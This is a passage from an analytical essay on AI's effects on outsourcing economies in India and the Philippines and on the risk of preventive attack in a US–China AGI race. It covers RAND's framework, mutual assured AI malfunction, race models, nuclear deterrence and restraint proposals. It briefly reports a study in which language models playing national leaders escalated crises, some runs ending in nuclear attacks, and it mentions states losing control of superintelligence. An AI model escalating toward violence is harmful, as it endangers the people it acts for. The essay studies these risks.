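Taiwan, in turn, has come to depend on demand for AI hardware. Its exports grew by about 35% in 2025, largely because of AI servers and chips, and its economy grew by more than 8%. A collapse in data-centre spending would hurt Taiwan much as the fall in demand for nitrate hurt Chile, even if nobody found a substitute for Taiwan's products.

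### Software and call centres in India and the Philippines

AI could replace exported office work, much as substitutes replaced the products of the nitrate towns and silk villages. India sells software and business services to Western companies, and the Philippines specialises in call centres. Many suppliers charge by the hour or by the number of staff. If AI halves the hours a job takes, a supplier paid by the hour earns half as much, unless clients order twice as much work or agree to pay for results instead.

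Any effect of AI on India's technology industry up to early 2026 shows more in slower hiring than in lost sales. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, estimated the industry's revenue at about $315 billion in the year to March 2026, up 6%. Companies added about 135,000 jobs that year, compared with about 450,000 four years earlier. But hiring was weakest in the year to March 2024, at about 60,000 new jobs, when AI agents could do very little. Much of the slowdown was therefore a return to normal after a hiring boom in the pandemic. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian company in the field, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2% of its staff, and its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI.

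The larger losses are still forecasts. In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, warned that employment in technology services and customer support could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031. It thought the right policies could instead create up to 4 million new jobs. Investors became more pessimistic in February 2026, when shares in Indian software companies fell steeply after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. Share prices reflect the earnings investors expect over many years, so the fall does not show that exports had already shrunk.

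The Philippine industry was also still growing. Its trade association put 2025 revenue at about $40 billion, up 5%, and employment at 1.9 million. In 2016 the International Labour Organization judged that 89% of the industry's workers were at high risk of automation over the next couple of decades, but the industry has added roughly 750,000 jobs since then. It is still falling behind its plan to reach $59 billion in revenue by 2028, which would now take growth of almost 14% a year. AI, weak demand abroad and competition from India could each explain part of the shortfall.

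Export totals would also be slow to show a fall in demand for outsourced work. Outsourcing contracts commonly run for several years, so a client who needs fewer people may wait until renewal to say so. New graduates would notice sooner, because a company that expects less work can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone.

The Philippines would suffer more than India. India's technology industry employs about 1% of workers, and its biggest firms can sell AI services themselves. In the Philippines the industry brings in about 8% of national income and employs perhaps 4% of workers, many of them in Manila and a few other cities. That share of workers is much smaller than the share who relied on silk in rural Japan. The Philippines also receives about $35 billion a year from citizens working abroad, including nurses, seafarers and domestic workers whose jobs AI does not yet threaten. Their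 money would help pay for imports, but it would not replace the salaries of call-centre workers who lost their jobs.

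## Whether an AI-driven shift would provoke preventive attack

A preventive attack depends on what leaders expect, so AI could provoke one before it had visibly changed any country's economy or army. Most writing on the subject concerns the United States and China. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company would soon build AGI, and that AGI would leave China at America's mercy, China would be the declining state even while its economy grew. The positions would be reversed if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

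### Reasons to expect an attack

Suppose Chinese leaders thought they had a 50% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 10% chance once the United States had AGI. Under Powell's condition, war between patient governments is then certain if it would destroy less than about 29% of what is at stake. Powell doubted that economic growth could cause such a sudden shift, but AGI could if it gave its owner overwhelming weapons.

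AI could also give governments less time to decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI that helps design its own successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". This might soon produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In 1914 German generals thought they had two or three years before Russia finished rearming. A government that expected an intelligence explosion might think it had months, which is very little time to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections.

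The leading country would also face the commitment problem. An American president might sincerely offer never to use AGI against China, but a later president could break the promise. The United States could share the technology, as in the old European practice of "compensation", but it would then give up its lead.

An attack could also be much less destructive than a war. Hackers might corrupt a training run without killing anyone or even revealing who sent them. If the attack would destroy only 2% of what is at stake, Powell's condition holds whenever the attacker expects its chances of winning to fall by more than about two percentage points. But Powell assumed that fighting settles the dispute, and sabotage may only postpone it.

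### The RAND framework

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a framework of variables for studying these pressures and applied it to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the study's later version.

One factor is the shift that leaders expect, including its size, speed and how long the advantage would last. Enthusiasts for AGI have suggested that it could bring irresistible weapons, a defence against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, or tools for manipulating another country's politics. Karl Mueller of RAND lists these hopes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry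 World House.

Another variable is how well an attack would work. An attacker could bomb data centres, chip factories or power lines, hack the models, or threaten or even kill researchers. The framework also includes how much money and how many lives each method would take, and how the victim would respond.

The remaining variable is how inevitable leaders think conflict is. They may think war is certain, as Moltke did in 1914, or expect the rival to make demands once it is strong enough.

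An invented example shows how the variables affect one another. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival dominated it, 1 by carrying out an attack, and 200 if the attack escalated into war. The table shows how likely domination must be for an attack to be worthwhile.

| Effect of the attack | 2% risk of escalation | 5% risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes half the danger | 10% | 22% |
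| Removes a tenth of the danger | 50% | Never worthwhile |

Even frightened leaders would find it hard to justify an attack that achieves little. But if they were certain that the larger war would come anyway, the risk of escalation would no longer count against attacking. A 2% chance of domination would then be enough to justify an attack that removed half the danger.

Burdette and Demelash found that attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. They still put the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

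A possible explanation for this last result is that a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while its rival, despite having more to fear, would still be guessing. The state with AGI might also be better able to attack and to defend itself. The closest precedent is American restraint during the atomic monopoly, when the United States had far too few bombs to guarantee victory.

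There is little evidence about how officials would think. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about an AGI race in which the participants who worried most about falling behind China were more willing to recommend action against Chinese AI. Participants' views on how long a first-mover advantage would last also influenced how much risk of a crisis they would accept. These results fit the framework, but the participants were playing roles and would not be held responsible for a war.

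### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims to turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. It proposes that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering ruin in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

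The argument starts with a state that is close to building superintelligence. That state could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals will therefore act before it succeeds. They might secretly sabotage training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. A government that foresees this has little reason to try to build superintelligence. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with rivals.

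In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see an advantage in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In an ordinary race, each side speeds up because the other does. Under MAIM, a state that pulled ahead would invite sabotage, so both would have a reason to slow down.

Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a state using MAIM has to decide that a rival's research has become intolerable while the research is still going on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this requires red lines that outsiders can monitor, as well as the ability and the will to enforce them. Security at the laboratories would have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and interfere.

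### Detection, red lines and escalation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied from RAND within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr's 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their objections and adds others. Between them, the two pieces argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat of a crippling attack is hard to believe. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

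False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a country carries out twenty large training runs a year, all harmless, and foreign analysts have a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a dangerous project. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 64%. Analysts could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then be more likely to miss a dangerous project.

MAIM might also encourage the fast, secret development it is meant to prevent, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals reacted might be able to block their sabotage. Mazarr and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

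A clear red line would help only somewhat. Mueller notes that a precise threat is more credible, but it also lets a rival see how far it can safely go. With a limit on the size of training runs, for instance, companies would have reason to stay just below it and improve their methods instead. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

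Better security for AI projects could raise the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if these projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, a state could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. The state would then have to choose between accepting a rival's lead and risking a war.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered the critics, arguing that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. This is a reason to expect sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Two governments might keep damaging each other's projects even if both would be better off stopping.

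### What the race models add

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches that result in a game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play usually makes cooperation easier because each side can punish cheating later, but an AGI breakthrough could end the game before any punishment comes.

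*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the decision to race. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and both have the same information about the benefits and dangers.

In an invented example of this set-up, finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second 2. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to finish first, and a country that accelerates alone finishes first 75% of the time. If the winner has accelerated, its less safe AGI harms both countries equally.

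| Choices | Payoffs if the harm is 2 | Payoffs if the harm is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.5 for that country, 2.5 for the other | 4.25 for that country, 0.25 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 4 each | 1 each |

When the harm is 2, each country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 4 instead of 6. When the harm is 5, neither country gains by being the first to break an agreement to go slowly. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it still does slightly better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that cooperation becomes more stable when the dangers outweigh the advantage of moving first, though countries may still race.

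These models cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack is, because their results follow from assumed payoffs. They also treat each country as one decision-maker. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as somewhat accurate for China, but notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. Still, Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that governments have more reason to cooperate when they believe AGI could harm the winner too.

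### AI and nuclear retaliation

Fearon doubts that AGI would justify a preventive war between nuclear powers. He argues in the RAND and Perry World House volume that a state able to destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones or factories are. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A large Chinese or American arsenal should give much more protection.

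Nuclear weapons have also changed what decides a conflict. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival can outbid a richer one that wants to dominate it. On this view, AGI could multiply American output without letting the United States dictate terms to China on matters China considers vital.

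To escape this condition, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons in one blow, or stop nearly all of those it missed. It would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. If there were 100 weapons and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, it would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each weapon, that would rise to about 90%. Nobody could test the plan beforehand.

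The defender could make the task harder with decoys and random movements. If a general chose the movements by tossing a coin in a closed room, a computer could not predict them without information about the toss. Cutting command systems off from other networks would make them harder to hack. If missile defences became very good, a state could deliver bombs by other routes, as Russia plans to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon even considers bombs that a state might smuggle into a rival's territory in advance.

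Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. AGI could still help a country seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. A state might be vulnerable until it had built countermeasures, which would take time. Fearon accepts that such fears could drive a new nuclear arms race and make a severe crisis more dangerous, though he considers a planned first strike unlikely.

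Leaders may also believe in a threat that is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power very differently. A hidden cyberattack could leave one side confident in weapons that no longer work. Both governments might then enter a nuclear crisis expecting to win.

Automation adds a separate danger, because a government that fears a first strike might let a computer decide whether to retaliate, so that the strike could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers AI unlikely to start a nuclear war soon.

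Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in invented crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues reported that all five models they tested showed some escalation and that a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Those models are now several generations old. They chose from a fixed list of actions, faced no real consequences, and may have been reproducing war stories from their training data. The results are a reason not to give such models control of weapons, but they are poor evidence about what human leaders would do.

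Nuclear weapons protect AI projects less well than they protect states, because few people would believe a threat to answer a corrupted training run with a nuclear strike. Mueller expects large attacks between great powers to be the easiest to deter, and small or deniable ones to be harder. The most likely preventive attack is therefore some form of sabotage, which is dangerous partly because of how the victim might respond.

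### How much an attack would achieve

An attack on AI would probably cause a shorter delay than Israel's raid on a single Iraqi reactor did. If a country's computing power doubles every year, and nothing else affects its progress, destroying a tenth of it sets the country back less than two months. An attacker would have to destroy about a third to erase the seven-month lead that American models have had, on average, over Chinese ones. Even then, companies could keep copies of their trained models elsewhere, and their engineers would still know how to build them.

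Taiwan's chip factories are a more tempting target than any one data centre. But attacking them would hurt buyers worldwide and could start the war over Taiwan that both governments have so far avoided.

Instead of attacking, China could also let American companies pay for the research, copy the results and try to put them to better use. Mueller calls this a "fast follower" strategy, and it would make espionage more useful than sabotage. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, expect the leading powers to reach important stages of AI too close together for one of them to reshape the world before the others catch up. Whether they are right depends on how fast AI comes to improve itself and how much of that progress companies can hide.

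### Would leaders notice in time?

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to affect factories and armies. A rival would then face no single moment when it had to act or submit, and governments would have time to adapt. But Krainin's model suggests that a long series of small losses can also lead to war if leaders see them coming.

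A sudden breakthrough inside a laboratory might also not provoke an attack, because foreign leaders could learn of it too late, as the Qing court did with British steamers. But rivals who know that such a breakthrough could stay secret may attack on suspicion alone, a danger Debs and Monteiro described for hidden weapons programmes. Such suspicion would have some basis, since the best American models spend some time in the laboratory before release.

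In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because governments would soon share an understanding of what they faced. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety. He adds that a state could feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

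Kreps's argument has the same weakness as the case for a fast overtaking, since the monthly risk may rise as the period gets shorter. It also depends on progress being open as well as fast, and a close race gives companies and governments more reasons to keep their progress secret. If progress were fast but secret, each side would have just as much to fear and less time to find out whether the fear was justified.

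Officials may be too unsure about AI to agree on any of this. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found that they were deeply uncertain about the technology and often had incompatible expectations of its effects. This uncertainty makes an expensive attack harder to justify, but it would not reassure a leader who believed the worst case meant the end of the state.

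### Could the leader promise restraint?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They assume for the sake of argument that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, although they doubt that this is technically possible.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with a country's promise not to dominate its rivals after a power shift. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may seem trivial after the shift. If a country would lose 5 by breaking its word and gain 100 by dominating its rivals, even a government planning to break the promise would make it. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that intentions can change. A government may be sincere now,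 but an election could replace it, or its leaders could grow more ambitious once they had the chance to dominate.

States often make promises credible by "tying hands", which means arranging things so that they would suffer for breaking them. A president who abandons a public pledge, for example, may lose votes or the trust of allies. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. Other countries normally punish bad faith in later dealings, and they could not do so if they had lost the power to bargain.

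Patell and Guest also consider measures that would make domination difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted it. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how its models behave, or use hardware controls to keep some AI systems from having particular capabilities. It could also change who in government may authorise the use of AI systems. More speculative ideas include holding something valuable in escrow, giving other countries defensive technology, and building systems that lose their abilities automatically. The stronger measures would need technical advances, and rivals would still have to verify that they worked.

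The task is easier if the rival is uncertain, as it probably would be. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then try to dominate China. Together these make a 15% chance of domination. Restraint measures that halved the chance of the United States trying to dominate China would reduce the total to 7.5%. In the earlier example, an attack that removed half the danger but carried a 2% risk of escalation would then no longer be worthwhile. The measures would not have to be completely convincing, or permanent if China expected to catch up.

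### Riding out the transition

Other proposals focus on making attacks fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They take the idea from the Cold War, when each superpower had less reason to strike first because the other's forces could survive the attack. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, not to win the race or slow it down.

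Mazarr proposes something similar, called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while improving their intelligence gathering and protecting their computers and infrastructure. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for the promises alone to be enough. Another RAND strategy, described by Clark in *Import AI 473*, recommends spending money now to keep as many options open as possible.

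These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether data centres should be easy to attack. Under MAIM, their vulnerability reassures rivals, who know they can stop a bid for dominance, whereas under the rideout strategy it tempts rivals to attack. As Mueller says, a country cannot maximise both protection and reassuring vulnerability. Protection seems the safer choice against small attacks, since it does not require anyone to judge a rival's progress correctly. But if rival leaders believed that a protected project would let its owner dominate them, protection could lead them to use more force.

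Some measures help under either view. Better ways to trace cyberattacks would make covert sabotage less attractive and reduce the chance of blaming the wrong country. Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power to an insecure rival. AI companies, however, have an incentive to exaggerate, because bold predictions attract investors.

### What governments have said and done

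American officials have talked about winning a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House's July 2025 AI plan also stressed national leadership. A rival could take such statements as a warning, but leading in AI is a much broader aim than using AGI to dominate other countries.

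The Pentagon has offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small compared with what the companies spend on AI, but the contracts connect them more closely with the state. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers already regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American power. China might therefore see a private project as a threat even if Washington did not control it.

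Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. These accounts come from outsiders interpreting a secretive government, who could miss a change of policy.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several other governments have given similar assurances, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them, especially one that was losing ground.

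The strongest American action against China's AI development so far has been economic, in the form of chip export controls in force since 2022. These controls put less pressure on China to fight than the 1941 oil embargo put on Japan, because China can make less advanced chips itself and its existing chips are not used up like fuel. China has responded by investing heavily in its own chip industry and restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need.
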